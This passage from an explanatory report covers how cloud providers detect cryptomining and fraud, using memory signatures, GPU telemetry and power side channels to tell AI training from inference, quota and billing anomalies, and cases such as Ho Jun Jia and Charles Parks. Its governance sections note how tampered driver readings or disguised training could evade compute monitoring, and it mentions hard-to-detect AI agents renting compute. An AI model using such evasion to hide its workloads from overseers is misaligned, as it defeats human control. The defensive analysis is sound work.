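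Google's $1 million offer suggests that it expects to miss few attacks, but the offer is weak evidence that the memory scanner in particular works well. Eight kinds of alert count as a warning under the terms, and only three come from the scanner. Two others report contact with known mining addresses or domains. The remaining three warn of leaked credentials, changes made through an anonymizing network, and activity by a previously dormant account, none of which is mining itself.

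If Google warned a customer about a leaked key and the customer ignored the warning, Google would owe nothing even if an intruder then used the key to mine for three weeks with a program the scanner didn't recognize. Google could therefore afford the offer even if the scanner missed a fair number of miners, as long as some other alert usually came first.

A published detection rate would be much better evidence, but Google's documentation gives neither that nor a false-positive rate, and neither the documentation nor the press coverage of the launch cites an independent test. Google invites customers to test the service by running a miner on an isolated machine, and at the launch it offered a harmless program that simulates mining. These tests can confirm that the scanner is on and recognizes software Google already knows about, but they can't show how many unfamiliar miners it would miss.

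The published list names 70 mining programs and families but omits SBRMiner-MULTI, which AWS found in the 2025 campaign in a container image that users had downloaded more than 100,000 times. One of Google's pattern rules or its generic alert might still detect this program.

### Why signatures work for mining

Signatures, meaning hashes or patterns taken from known software, work well against miners partly because there are few mining programs. A miner has to compute its algorithm very quickly to earn even the small amounts typical of cloud mining. Writing such a program takes skill, and free ones already exist, so most intruders have little reason to write their own. A list of 70 programs can plausibly cover a large share of the miners in use. Intruders who do write or modify a miner can rename it or rearrange its code, but it still needs the constants that the pattern rules match.

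The algorithm also usually reveals the program's purpose. Software that runs the full CryptoNight routine on a rented server is almost certainly mining. Scrypt and AES are less specific to mining, since password systems also use Scrypt and ordinary encryption software uses AES. The hash list also includes Geth, which many companies run to take part in the Ethereum network without mining. Google therefore has good reason to ask customers to confirm what a program does before deleting it.

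Google states that mining on its cloud violates its terms of service, and AWS requires written approval for it. A provider that finds a miner can therefore intervene without proving that the account was stolen, even if the tenant pays every bill.

Signatures would be much less useful against a paying AI agent, since it would run much the same software as honest customers. A signature could help find a particular agent if investigators had already recovered its software and that software still ran in unencrypted main memory. It couldn't identify an unknown agent that used standard tools, because the tools' code doesn't show whether a responsible person is directing the work.

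## Recognizing a workload from GPU utilization, power and hardware counters

A cloud provider can measure how heavily customers' programs use the hardware, and in what pattern, without reading their memory. Researchers first used such measurements to detect cryptocurrency mining. More recently, they have tried to use them to tell whether a GPU is training an AI model, running a trained one, or doing something unrelated to AI.

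### What a busy GPU proves

GPU utilization is easy to measure but is weak evidence of what the workload is. Nvidia's software reports it as the percentage of time the GPU was running at least one piece of code, regardless of how much of the chip that code used. A program that constantly uses a small part of the chip therefore scores 100%, the same as one that constantly uses all of it.

Steady high utilization does little to distinguish mining from other GPU workloads. Miners keep a GPU near full load because every pause means fewer guesses. People training models do the same because they pay rent even when the GPU is idle. Inference, running a trained model to answer requests, tends to be more uneven, but a popular service can keep its GPUs busy around the clock.

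Low utilization doesn't rule out mining either. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019) describes miners that suspend themselves while the victim is using the computer. It calls monitoring processor load alone ineffective, because this leads to both false alarms and misses. In a test, a prototype that relied on each program's GPU load and GPU memory use found 80% of the miners but wrongly flagged 20% of the other programs.

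In 2014, researchers proposed training a classifier on the usage figures that the cloud software OpenStack already collects for billing. But totals and averages smooth out the second-by-second variation that helps distinguish one kind of heavy work from another.

Utilization is more useful to someone who knows what a machine should be doing. If a test server that is normally idle at night runs at full load until morning, its owner has good reason to investigate, but the provider usually can't tell whether the owner started a long job.

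### What finer measurements add

Two programs can both keep a GPU fully busy while one spends most of its time on arithmetic and the other mostly waits for data from the card's memory. Ethereum's former mining algorithm fetched data from random places in a table of several gigabytes, so memory speed limited it. Training a large model consists mainly of multiplying large matrices, which keeps the arithmetic units much busier. Measuring memory traffic can therefore distinguish programs that have the same utilization.

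Power draw over time can reveal the steps of a computation. A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes data and makes predictions. The backward pass works out how each weight contributed to the errors, and the optimizer update adjusts the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that training is most recognizable by its optimizer update. They expect memory speed to limit this phase, which would explain why the GPU draws noticeably less power during it.

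Traffic between GPUs can also help distinguish model training from mining. GPUs that train a model together must combine their results at every update, which produces regular bursts of traffic. GPUs used for mining don't need to share results, because each can make its guesses without knowing what the others have tried.

Hardware performance counters give the most detail. A provider can read a CPU's counters with almost no slowdown, but collecting detailed GPU profiles can slow a job enormously. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) discusses a system called WAVE, which distinguishes kinds of inference with 87% to 93% accuracy. WAVE uses an Nvidia debugging tool that adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. A one-hour job would therefore take 13 to 54 hours, which customers would not tolerate.

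### Miners in the performance counters

The best-known counter-based detector for clouds is MineGuard, presented in *Mining on Someone Else's Dime* (Tahir, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2017). It runs on the hypervisor or the host operating system and takes 26 measurements of CPU activity over two seconds, including instructions executed, cache misses and memory loads. It classifies these measurements with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

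Miners can be recognized from these readings because they repeat the same short calculation millions of times, which produces a steady pattern. Most other programs move through different phases. A video encoder, for example, produces rhythmic but irregular readings. Three separately written Bitcoin miners gave nearly the same readings because they all had to run the same algorithm. That requirement also makes it hard to change the constants that Google's scanner looks for in memory.

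Tahir and colleagues tested MineGuard on miners for eight currencies and on 39 legitimate programs from four standard benchmark collections. The legitimate programs' tasks included web search, data caching, graph analysis, video encoding, molecular simulation and playing Go. The measurements slowed the machine by less than 0.01%. The table gives the error rates for individual two-second samples, first for currencies in MineGuard's training data and then for currencies left out of it.

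| Where the programs ran | Known currencies: harmless samples flagged | Known currencies: mining samples missed | New currencies: harmless samples flagged | New currencies: mining samples missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly on the server | 0.22% | 0.29% | 4.50% | 2.58% |
| In a virtual machine | 0.27% | 0.26% | 5.63% | 4.52% |
| In a virtual machine with other programs running | 2.12% | 0.04% | 6.77% | 2.53% |

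MineGuard's usually cited 99.7% detection rate applies to known currencies on an otherwise idle machine. Running other programs alongside the miner raised the false-positive rate about eightfold, and rented machines often run several programs at once. For new currencies, MineGuard wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless samples. Tahir and colleagues consider this case unlikely, because a new currency's developers have to publish its algorithm before anyone can mine it, which gives the provider time to record its pattern.

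MineGuard's developers also tried classifying each program by the majority result across its samples. This removed every false positive, even with new currencies, but missed between 8% and 16% of the mining programs. They argue that a missed miner will probably run long enough for a later scan to catch it. That is a good argument if the misses are random, but MineGuard could miss a mining algorithm every time if it happens to resemble ordinary software.

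There is much less evidence on GPUs. Tahir and colleagues used one Nvidia gaming card, the GTX 960, and took one set of readings at the end of each two-minute run because their profiling tool couldn't sample a program while it was running. They compared four miners with six other programs on two of the 28 available GPU measurements. The miners ran fewer threads (parallel strands of a program) at once and used far more of a kind of memory that programmers normally avoid because it is slow. Mining algorithms need so many registers, the chip's fastest storage, that some of their data spills into this slower memory.

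These differences are clear and have a convincing explanation, but the published error rates don't separate GPU miners from CPU miners. The six programs also came from collections meant mainly for scientific computing. A provider today would need to know how mining compares with training and serving large language models, which hardly existed in 2017.

Gangwal and colleagues tested a similar method on two laptops. They compared mining 11 currencies, each with a different algorithm, with 11 ordinary tasks, including 3D rendering, video encoding, a Skype call, a computer game and training a small machine-learning model. Ten of the currencies were handled by the ten largest mining pools, and the eleventh, Quark, replaced one that the researchers couldn't mine on a CPU. For each program they made fifty 30-second recordings of 28 CPU events. Their random forest classified every recording correctly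 on one laptop and 99.9% of them on the other, and five-second recordings worked nearly as well.

Those scores measure how well the classifier recognizes programs it was trained on. Gangwal and colleagues trained it on 90% of the recordings and tested it on the rest, so the same 11 ordinary tasks appeared in both groups. They also tested it on unfamiliar Bitcoin mining programs, where it was still at least 99.7% accurate, but not on unfamiliar legitimate programs, which are mostly what it would encounter in a cloud. Readings from one processor model couldn't be used to recognize miners on another, so a provider would have to record every algorithm again for each type of chip it rents out.

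Gangwal and colleagues left GPUs to future work. Later researchers confirmed that a detector based on CPU counters fails when the miner moves to the GPU, and that adding GPU measurements restores its accuracy. Others detected GPU mining without counters, using the magnetic field around the card. They reported finding over 98% of miners on 14 GPU models while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.7% of other programs.

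Jay Abbott, who founded a security-testing company, told Communications of the ACM that magnetic detection could interest companies such as Amazon and Google. But he wanted to see its false-positive rate on work that resembles mining, such as rendering or cracking password hashes. Such work is a good test for any of these detectors. Password cracking also involves hashing one guess after another, so it is much harder to tell from mining than a Skype call is.

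### Nvidia's hash-rate limiter

Nvidia tried to recognize mining on its graphics cards in February 2021, when miners were buying so many that gamers couldn't find any. It designed the software for its new RTX 3060 to detect Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half. Nvidia didn't publish exactly what the software looked for. The algorithm's constant random reads from a very large table would have been an obvious clue, since few games do anything similar.

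In March 2021, Nvidia accidentally released a test version of the card's driver (the software that controls it) without the limit. That spring, the company extended the limiter to newly made versions of other cards. By August, a mining program could recover about 70% of the full hash rate on the restricted cards. In May 2022, about 15 months after the limiter was introduced, the mining marketplace NiceHash offered software that recovered all of it. Four months later, Ethereum stopped using proof of work, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

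The limiter covered only one algorithm, so the cards could mine many other currencies at full speed. Anyone with a card at home could also change a mining program and see at once from the hash rate whether the limiter still detected it. A cloud provider can keep its detector on its own systems and investigate an account quietly, so a miner has far less to learn from. The limiter's short life therefore suggests that controls in the user's hands are easy to defeat, more than that mining is hard to recognize.

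### Telling training from inference

Interest in recognizing AI workloads comes largely from proposals to regulate the training of powerful models. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. One proposal for an international agreement would restrict large training runs but allow inference, and another would have cloud providers keep records and check that customers follow the rules. Any such scheme needs a way to tell training from inference. A developer could split a large run across several providers to stay under a reporting threshold, and each provider would then have to recognize its own part.

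Earlier researchers had shown that they could recognize workloads this way when nobody was hiding anything. In 2022, a group at MIT published labelled recordings of jobs from the university's Supercloud computing system and challenged other researchers to identify the type of neural network behind each job from processor measurements. Users had run these jobs openly, for their own work.

Rahman and Tajdari used nine basic readings that Nvidia GPUs have provided since about 2016: GPU and memory utilization, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the rest of the computer. They took each reading once a second, which didn't measurably slow the GPU. They made 1,404 recordings on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to Nvidia's B200 for data centres. Of these, 867 were of training and 352 of inference. The other 185 included scientific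 computing, rendering, idle GPUs and 36 recordings of cryptocurrency mining.

Rahman and Tajdari's random forest identified whether a GPU was training a model with 98.2% accuracy, using 30-second windows of readings. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy. The researchers note that a provider could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, which would flag fewer honest customers but miss more training. A regulator looking for secret training runs would probably accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer runs.

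The classifier also coped with unfamiliar work better than the laptop study could show. When the researchers tested it on an ordinary workload left out of the training data, accuracy averaged 97.6%. When they left out one GPU model at a time, it still scored at least 99.4% on undisguised work. A classifier trained only on a consumer card often did worse than chance on data-centre GPUs. Gangwal and colleagues found that readings from one processor don't carry over to another, but this problem seems manageable for GPUs if the provider collects examples from a good variety of them.

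Rahman and Tajdari attribute their success partly to the energy that training requires. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. They argue that a developer can spread this energy use over time or train less, but can't avoid it. They also cite measurements from Microsoft's cloud in which inference drew less power than training.

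This argument is sound for total energy but less helpful to someone watching a single GPU, because the provider can measure how much electricity the GPU uses but not how much text it processes. Running inference on three times as much text uses about as much energy as training, and a busy inference service might well process that much. In many of these cases, the provider has to tell the two apart by how the readings change over time. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses several measures of how regular and how variable the readings are.

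Training on several GPUs was easier to recognize than training on one. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the exchanges between GPUs during each training step. Their nine readings don't include traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia GPUs, so the classifier probably picked up the exchanges through their effect on power and utilization. A provider that also measured NVLink traffic might do better. Rahman and Tajdari also tried disguising training as other work. A classifier trained on some disguises recognized nearly all new ones on several GPUs but missed considerably more on a single GPU.

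### Who controls the readings

All these results depend on readings that the tenant has not tampered with. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant controls its own programs but not the operating system underneath, which is realistic for a service that runs customers' containers on the provider's own system. However, providers often assign a whole GPU to a virtual machine, and the driver that supplies most of the readings then runs inside that machine. A tenant with full control of it could switch off the reporting or send false figures. The provider would then have to rely on what it can measure from outside, such as the server's power draw and temperature.

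Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU, and sampled the current ten million times a second for five seconds at a time. They made 930 recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including idling. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other activity with 97% accuracy, even for language models that weren't in its training data.

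The probe couldn't register a constant current, and the classifier didn't use the signal's strength, so classification depended entirely on the rhythm of the fluctuations. This is good evidence that a provider can recognize training without knowing a GPU's average power use. Accuracy barely fell when the researchers kept only one in every 256 measurements, so the method doesn't need such fast recording either.

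Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single GPU and models of at most 21 billion parameters, much smaller than the largest in use. They also arranged the tests so that every five-second recording of training contained at least one complete optimizer update. Updates can be further apart in a larger training run, so a short recording might miss the most recognizable part of the cycle. A provider could record for longer, and unlike an outside inspector, it already has physical access to its servers. But it would still have to buy and maintain sensors for a very large number of GPUs.

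*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes running small timed measurements on the GPU when neither the computer nor the GPU's own readings can be trusted. The measurements take longer if other work is competing for the chip or its memory, so the delays indicate how heavily someone is using the GPU. The results show that these delays reveal patterns of use. This method could expose a GPU that its operator falsely reports as idle, but showing that a GPU is busy does not identify the work it is doing.

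### The kind of work and the person behind it

Even a detector that recognized AI work perfectly would not show whether the person running the work is entitled to use the machine. If two tenants run the same language model with the same software on the same type of GPU and receive similar requests, their utilization, power draw and counters will be similar, even if one has a valid contract and the other is using stolen credentials.

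So few legitimate customers mine cryptocurrency that recognizing a mining algorithm is strong evidence of unauthorized use. But a provider that recognizes AI training or inference has usually found an ordinary customer. The yes-or-no version of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier only separates training from everything else, because the rules it is meant to support concern training. It therefore puts a GPU that runs a chatbot in the same category as one that renders a film or sits idle.

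The type of work is more informative when the provider knows what the tenant has said it will do. If a customer has declared that it only serves a finished model, signs of training would contradict the declaration, and the provider could ask for an explanation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores this idea with supply-current measurements from an H200, including cases in which training takes place during declared serving. However, ordinary cloud customers seldom have to declare their workloads, and a tenant with something to hide could truthfully declare that it runs inference.

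## Sudden provisioning, quota requests and unpaid bills

Hijackers have to order machines before they can mine, and for every order the provider records who requested which machines, when, and in which region. The billing system later adds whether anyone paid. These records don't identify the program running on the machines, but the best-documented cases of cloud mining came to light largely because the orders looked nothing like the customer's earlier ones, or because a bill went unpaid. The size of the orders mattered less than one might expect.

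### Why hijackers order so much so quickly

Mining income depends on machine-hours, so a thousand machines running for ten hours earn about as much as ten machines running for six weeks. Someone mining on their own hardware could choose either. A hijacker doesn't pay for the machines and has to assume that the customer or the provider will shut them down within days, so it makes sense to order as many as possible at once. The attackers Microsoft watched staggered their orders a little, but they still had to start machines very quickly to make a profit.

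In one of those attacks, the intruder in Microsoft's Azure cloud started machines with Nvidia GPUs in one region after another, finishing within three hours. Microsoft's analysts found the same pattern in several hijacked subscriptions, the units Azure uses to group and bill a customer's resources. The pattern was regular enough for them to link it to a particular attacker.

Attackers can work this fast because providers such as Azure sell services that start and manage many identical machines together. Honest customers use these services for large calculations. Wiz, a cloud security company, describes an attack on a customer in education in which the intruder used a guest account to create more than 200 containers. Each request in such an attack is valid by itself, but Microsoft argues that automated requests almost always form an unusual pattern, which differs between attackers.

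The customer's quota limits how much computing power an intruder can use. Intruders who lack permission to raise it use whatever is available, often exhausting it in several regions. They can leave failed orders for different types of processor, which Microsoft lists as a warning sign. Raising the quota is riskier, because Microsoft reviews increases and grants some only through a support ticket. Even so, some attackers obtained increases up to a month before starting any machines.

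A quota request can therefore give far more warning than a connection to a mining pool, which appears only once the miner is running. Quota increases are among the first things Microsoft's incident responders look for when they suspect that someone is abusing a customer's resources, especially several increases in a short time or increases in regions the customer doesn't normally use.

Sudden quota requests aren't specific to mining, though. *Cloud shadows* (Pranavahebbar, 2025), a post on a Microsoft security blog, describes a campaign that began in June 2025 against poorly protected student and pay-as-you-go accounts. The attacker used a hijacked account to file a support ticket asking for 960 processor cores across multiple regions, and a guest account added during the attack made a similar request. The attacker used the machines mostly to guess passwords and send spam. The hijacked account's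 machines lasted three hours and the guest account's lasted a full day, which the post presents as a reminder that guest access often remains until someone explicitly revokes it.

### Comparing an account with its own past

Microsoft noticed three other unusual signs in the three-hour attack. The user accounts that ordered the machines had never ordered any before, the customer had never used GPUs, and the machines were in regions where the customer didn't normally operate. None of these signs depends on how many machines the intruder ordered. Ten GPUs would be unusual for a law firm that has only ever hosted a website, but not for an animation studio.

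Mass driver installation can be another sign, after the machines start but before they mine. A rented GPU machine may need a driver, and attackers have used an Azure feature to install drivers on many machines at once. Microsoft suggests looking for sudden mass installations, especially by a user who has never used the feature.

A detector based on these signs raises an alarm when a new order differs from the account's past orders. It can also flag honest customers. A company starting its first AI project will order GPUs it has never used, perhaps in a new region because its usual one has none available. Microsoft recommends extra alerts for customers who rarely create machines or raise quotas, but warns that such alerts depend heavily on the customer's circumstances.

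A provider can avoid many of these false alarms by flagging only users who have both an unusual order and an unusual sign-in. Suppose one honest user in 200 has a risky-looking sign-in on a given day, and one in 1,000 orders an unfamiliar type of machine. Among a million honest users, the sign-in rule alone would raise 5,000 false alarms a day and the order rule 1,000. If the two events were unrelated, only about five users would trigger both rules on the same day. The real number would be higher, because an employee who travels abroad to set up a new office might trigger both, but it would probably still be small enough to investigate.

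Microsoft's products include alerts of this kind, such as one for a quota change after a risky sign-in. In the cases Microsoft investigated, intruders' sign-ins with stolen credentials received high risk scores, often because they came through proxy services or from unusual locations. The combined rule would miss an intruder whose sign-in looked normal, so it makes sense to keep a separate alarm for the most extreme orders.

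Some intruders also make the customer's history harder to use by moving a subscription out of the victim's tenant and into another, often one they control. Microsoft calls this subscription hijacking. The victim's administrators then lose sight of some of the activity. Part of the record stays with the subscription and part accumulates in the new tenant, which makes it difficult to reconstruct what happened.

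A correct alert doesn't help if people ignore it. In the campaign that Pranavahebbar describes, a single attacking machine set off more than 800,000 security alerts within days, which overwhelmed the people reading them. Security staff often dismissed alerts as harmless because the activity came from Azure's own addresses.

### A $500,000 bill at USAID

In the autumn of 2024, an intruder mining cryptocurrency ran up about $500,000 in Azure charges for the US Agency for International Development (USAID), according to FedScoop's *Even the US government can fall victim to cryptojacking*. The intruder guessed the password of an administrator account in a test environment, used that account to create a second one, and mined with both. USAID learned of the breach from Microsoft.

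The agency hadn't been continuously monitoring its cloud system's security alerts, and started doing so afterwards. It also deleted the accounts used in the attack, tightened its password rules and required multi-factor authentication for every account.

A spike in spending is easier to see in the costs of a single project or subscription than in an organization's total. The USAID Office of Inspector General's *Cloud Computing* (September 2024) cites agency officials who put the agency's cloud spending at $47.6 million. The mining charges, roughly half a million dollars, were about 1% of that, which someone reading only the total could take for ordinary variation. The same charges would probably have stood out sharply against the test environment's usual costs.

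Invoices also arrive late. AWS normally bills by the month, so a miner that starts at the beginning of the month could run for four weeks before the customer receives an invoice. The provider meters use as it happens and can see the charges building up. The Microsoft case is good evidence that a provider can notice something its customer has missed, but FedScoop doesn't report how long the miners ran or whether Microsoft contacted the agency because of the spending, the new machines or something else.

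### The campaign against AWS customers in November 2025

AWS published a much fuller account of the campaign that began on 2 November 2025, whose pool addresses and mining software were mentioned earlier. It gives the sequence of requests that the intruder made in customers' accounts, and most of those requests were orders for machines.

The intruder first signed in with stolen credentials that had nearly full administrative powers. The connection came from an outside hosting company, its network and location were unusual for the account, and GuardDuty raised an alert for anomalous behaviour. The intruder then looked up the account's quotas and made several test requests to start machines. A test request checks whether the user has permission without starting a machine, so it costs nothing and attracts less attention. AWS suggests that customers who don't normally make such requests treat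 them as an early warning.

Mining began ten minutes after the break-in, which left little time to respond. The intruder asked the container service for ten copies of the mining container at a time, each with up to 16 processors. The intruder also set up 14 auto-scaling groups, which customers normally use to add virtual machines when a website is busy and remove them when it is quiet. Each group was set to start with 20 machines and grow to as many as 999.

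Together the 14 groups would have started with 280 machines and could have grown to nearly 14,000. Few customers have a quota near that, and the intruder probably didn't expect to reach it. Setting a very high maximum is a way to request everything the account allows. Once the groups had used up the quota available to them, the intruder started more machines individually to use what was left.

Some of the groups requested GPU and machine-learning machines from AWS's discounted spare capacity, and the others requested ordinary processors at the standard price. AWS applies separate quotas to the two kinds of purchase, so the intruder could use both. A legitimate customer would seldom want so many kinds of machine at once, because software usually runs best on one or two of them. A miner can use nearly any kind, so a request for such a wide mix is itself a useful clue.

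The intruder also turned on a setting that prevents anyone from deleting a machine until they switch the setting off. Customers use it to protect important servers from accidental deletion. Here it slowed down the people trying to remove the miners, and it could defeat automatic clean-up tools. The intruder also created a new user with full access to AWS's email service, and AWS thinks this user was meant for phishing. A customer who only deleted the miners would have left that user in place.

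GuardDuty's engineers discovered the campaign when they noticed similar techniques in several customers' accounts. All the requests came from Python scripts, and the auto-scaling groups' names followed a fixed scheme. A single customer might have explained away the strange names or an unfamiliar script. Only AWS could see that unrelated customers had acquired the same ones at about the same time. Being able to compare accounts is a big advantage for the provider, and it doesn't require any one account to have a long history.

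GuardDuty's Extended Threat Detection feature also automatically links events from different sources that seem to belong to one attack and reports them as a single finding of critical severity. In this campaign, those events included anomalous use of credentials and contact with known mining addresses. A security team can act much more easily on one report that an intruder has taken over a group of machines than on separate alerts about sign-ins, quotas and domain lookups.

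Readers can do little to check AWS's claim that its detection is highly effective, because the post omits how many customers the intruder reached, what the mining cost them, how long the machines ran before someone stopped them, and the false-positive rate. The alerts for mining pools also fired, so we can't tell from this campaign how well AWS would have done with the ordering records alone. The campaign is still strong evidence that mass hijacking leaves many traces in those records within minutes.

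### Ho Jun Jia and the borrowed name

Intruders in a hijacked account use it differently from its owner, but a fraudster who opens a new account has no past usage to be compared against. In the case of Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean also known as Matthew Ho, the provider seems to have relied on someone else's reputation.

According to the Singapore Police Force's *Crime Files*, Ho forged US driving licences for members of a dark-web forum in 2017 and gained access to the personal details of 70 people in return. One of them was Marc Merrill, a co-founder of Riot Games. Ho took over Merrill's online credit card account and created an email address in his name. He then opened accounts with AWS and Google as Merrill.

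The US indictment quoted by O'Gara (2019) alleges that Ho associated himself with the company of one of his victims, "a legitimate and sizable AWS customer", to gain access to premium services. An established games company can plausibly need thousands of servers at short notice, for example when it launches a game. A cloud provider might therefore welcome an order from one of the company's founders that would look absurd from an unknown individual in Singapore.

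The US Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power* alleges that Ho tricked providers into giving him more computing power and letting him pay later. He was briefly one of AWS's largest users by volume, yet AWS served him for about 12 weeks, which suggests that size alone is not enough to expose a miner quickly.

Ho had charged the bills to Merrill's card, and Merrill's financial staff paid some of them before anyone detected the fraud. They presumably mistook the charges for a normal business expense, as staff at a company that already used AWS might. To AWS, this looked like a customer with a well-known name running up large bills and paying at least some of them.

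AWS kept providing services after a $1.8 million bill went unpaid, according to The Star. It suspended the account in January 2018, after repeated emails to the supposed Merrill failed to obtain payment. By then it had supplied about $5.2 million of computing. HostAdvice's *Singaporean Deceived AWS and Google For Cloud Computing Services* dates the suspension to 27 January. Google suspended its "Merrill" account on 23 February, after telling Ho that it couldn't accept his payment. It had supplied about $250,000 of services, which Ho evidently kept using for nearly four weeks after AWS's suspension.

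Both suspensions followed a failure to pay. None of these reports mentions a provider recognizing the mining, although Ho was mining Ether on a very large scale. The bank later disputed the charges, and AWS and Google refunded them after their own investigations. Singapore's police began investigating in March 2019 and arrested Ho that September, well after the accounts had closed. He pleaded guilty in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

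Ho had another AWS account in the name of Harold Borland, another person whose details he had obtained. He used only $21 of services on it between November 2017 and April 2018, and was still using it almost three months after AWS suspended the main account. A provider has little reason to investigate a $21 debt, and a few weeks of failed payments would look like the result of an expired card, which many honest customers have.

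### Charles Parks and the invented training company

Charles Parks, a Nebraska man, ran a similar fraud between January and August 2021. Prosecutors said he took more than $3.5 million of computing from two providers and mined nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. Data Center Dynamics reports that about $2.5 million was taken from a company based in Seattle and more than $969,000 from one in Redmond, which points to Amazon and Microsoft. Those figures work out to roughly $3.60 of computing for each dollar mined, so Parks would have lost heavily if he had paid, even during a boom in cryptocurrency prices.

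Parks registered many accounts under different names, some tied to two companies he ran, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC. Bitdefender, a security company, reports that he started thousands of high-powered machines. The US Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Case* describes how he persuaded the providers to raise his service levels and defer his bills. Ho had obtained the same two concessions.

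The providers asked Parks about questionable data usage and his growing unpaid balances. According to the US Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, he told one of them that he was building a global online training company that would serve 10,000 students at the same time. Neither the company nor the students existed, but the story was a sensible explanation for a sudden need for computing power, and it would have been hard to disprove from the orders alone.

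A provider could have compared Parks's explanation with how the machines behaved. A new training site would have few students, and they would log in more at some hours than others, whereas mining keeps every machine busy day and night. Prosecutors don't mention in their releases whether either provider made this comparison, which would have taken more effort than accepting a written reply.

Unpaid bills hindered Parks more than the questions did, but not for long. Reddick's *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking* reports, citing the indictment, that one provider suspended accounts for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity". Parks had five accounts with that provider, under various names and email addresses, and twice he was using a new one within a day of a suspension.

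The provider had therefore identified the fraud but failed to recognize the same person when he came back. It had judged each account by its own record, so each new account looked clean. To catch him sooner, it would have had to link the accounts through something they shared, such as a payment method, a company or the way he ordered machines. AWS linked hijacked accounts in 2025 through similarities in their orders. Parks later boasted in a video that he had spent ten days writing a script to use at scale, so his accounts may well have resembled one another too.

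Prosecutors don't explain in their releases why the scheme ended in August 2021. Police arrested Parks in April 2024, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December. In August 2025, a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz he had bought with the proceeds.

### Size, credit and the questions a provider can ask

Ho and Parks used more computing power than most honest customers ever do, and both continued for months. Cloud providers want large orders, and many legitimate customers grow suddenly, so blocking every new account with rapidly rising use would also turn away promising companies. Heavy use can lead a provider to ask questions, as it may have with Parks, but someone with a plausible story can answer them.

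These two cases probably make checks on size look weaker than they are. If a provider refuses to enlarge an account on its second day, prosecutors are unlikely to bring charges and newspapers are unlikely to report it, so the known frauds are the ones that got past the early checks. Nobody has published how many applicants for large quotas turn out to be miners, or how many of those miners a provider turns away, so how often the checks work is unknown.

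Pranavahebbar recommends treating quota as a credit limit, with alerts when a customer uses a lot of it quickly or in many regions. The comparison is good because a provider that bills in arrears is lending to its customers. A customer who is billed monthly and has quota for $60,000 of machines a day can owe about $1.8 million before the first payment is due. Some quotas for GPU machines on Azure's machine-learning service start at zero, so new customers have to request quota before using those machines.

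More frequent billing also limits the loss. Ho's use of AWS averaged about $62,000 a day, or roughly $1.9 million a month. With weekly billing, AWS would have discovered a failure to pay after about $430,000 of use. AWS's customer agreement allows it to bill more often than monthly if it reasonably suspects that an account is fraudulent or at risk of non-payment. Ho and Parks instead persuaded providers to let them pay later than other customers, and left some bills unpaid.

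## Free plans and build services

Ho and Parks had to talk providers into giving them credit, but freejackers use the computing power that services already give away in free plans. Build services were a favourite target in 2020 and 2021, and several ended their free plans or sharply reduced them.

### How a build service ends up running a miner

Developers keep a project's code in a repository, along with a file that lists the commands for building and testing it. Whenever someone changes the code, the build service starts a fresh virtual machine, runs these commands, reports the result and shuts the machine down. Projects build and test software in different ways, so the service has to accept almost any command. If one of the commands starts a mining program, the service runs it like any other until the job ends or reaches its time limit.

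Some miners do this in repositories of their own. *Crypto miners are killing free CI*, a post by Chen for the build service LayerCI, describes a GitHub account whose only repository changed every hour, 717 times in one month. GitHub Actions made the changes automatically, and each change started mining jobs on four other build services. This earned about $77 a month at the April 2021 peak price of WebDollar, the coin being mined.

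Other miners use a stranger's project. Anyone on GitHub can copy a public project, edit the copy (a fork) and propose the edit to the original project in a pull request. Many projects test each pull request automatically, so that the maintainers, the people who run the project, know whether it works before they read it. In the spring of 2021, attackers looked for such projects, added mining commands to forks of them and filed pull requests. Filing the request was enough to make GitHub start a virtual machine and run the miner, even if the maintainers never accepted it, as a Dutch security engineer named Perdok explained in The Record's *GitHub investigating crypto-mining campaign abusing its server infrastructure*.

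The projects could suffer too, because GitHub's defences against abuse might block the maintainers' accounts. Some maintainers acted before GitHub did. On 5 April, Davis (2021) told fellow developers of the Pulp project in *Locking down Github Actions* that he had restricted what GitHub Actions could run in their repositories and had switched it off in those that didn't use it.

GitHub (2021) announced two changes on 22 April. When someone contributes to a project for the first time, a maintainer now has to approve the pull request before GitHub runs any of its commands. The approval covers only the version the maintainer has seen, so an attacker can't get a harmless change approved and then add a miner. GitHub also began penalizing the account that hosts the fork instead of the project that received the pull request. At first maintainers couldn't opt out of the approval rule, but GitHub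 later let them choose whether it applies only to people who are new to GitHub, to every outside contributor, or to something in between.

The approval rule requires little work from GitHub, because the maintainers do the checking, and they know better than GitHub what belongs in their project. But it doesn't help when miners use their own repositories, since they can approve whatever they like. It also fails if the miner logs in as someone the project already trusts. In *Cryptocurrency is a disaster*, DeVault (2021) lists using leaked passwords among the tactics he had seen or heard of. DeVault founded SourceHut, a small code-hosting company whose build service was under attack at the time.

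### PurpleUrchin

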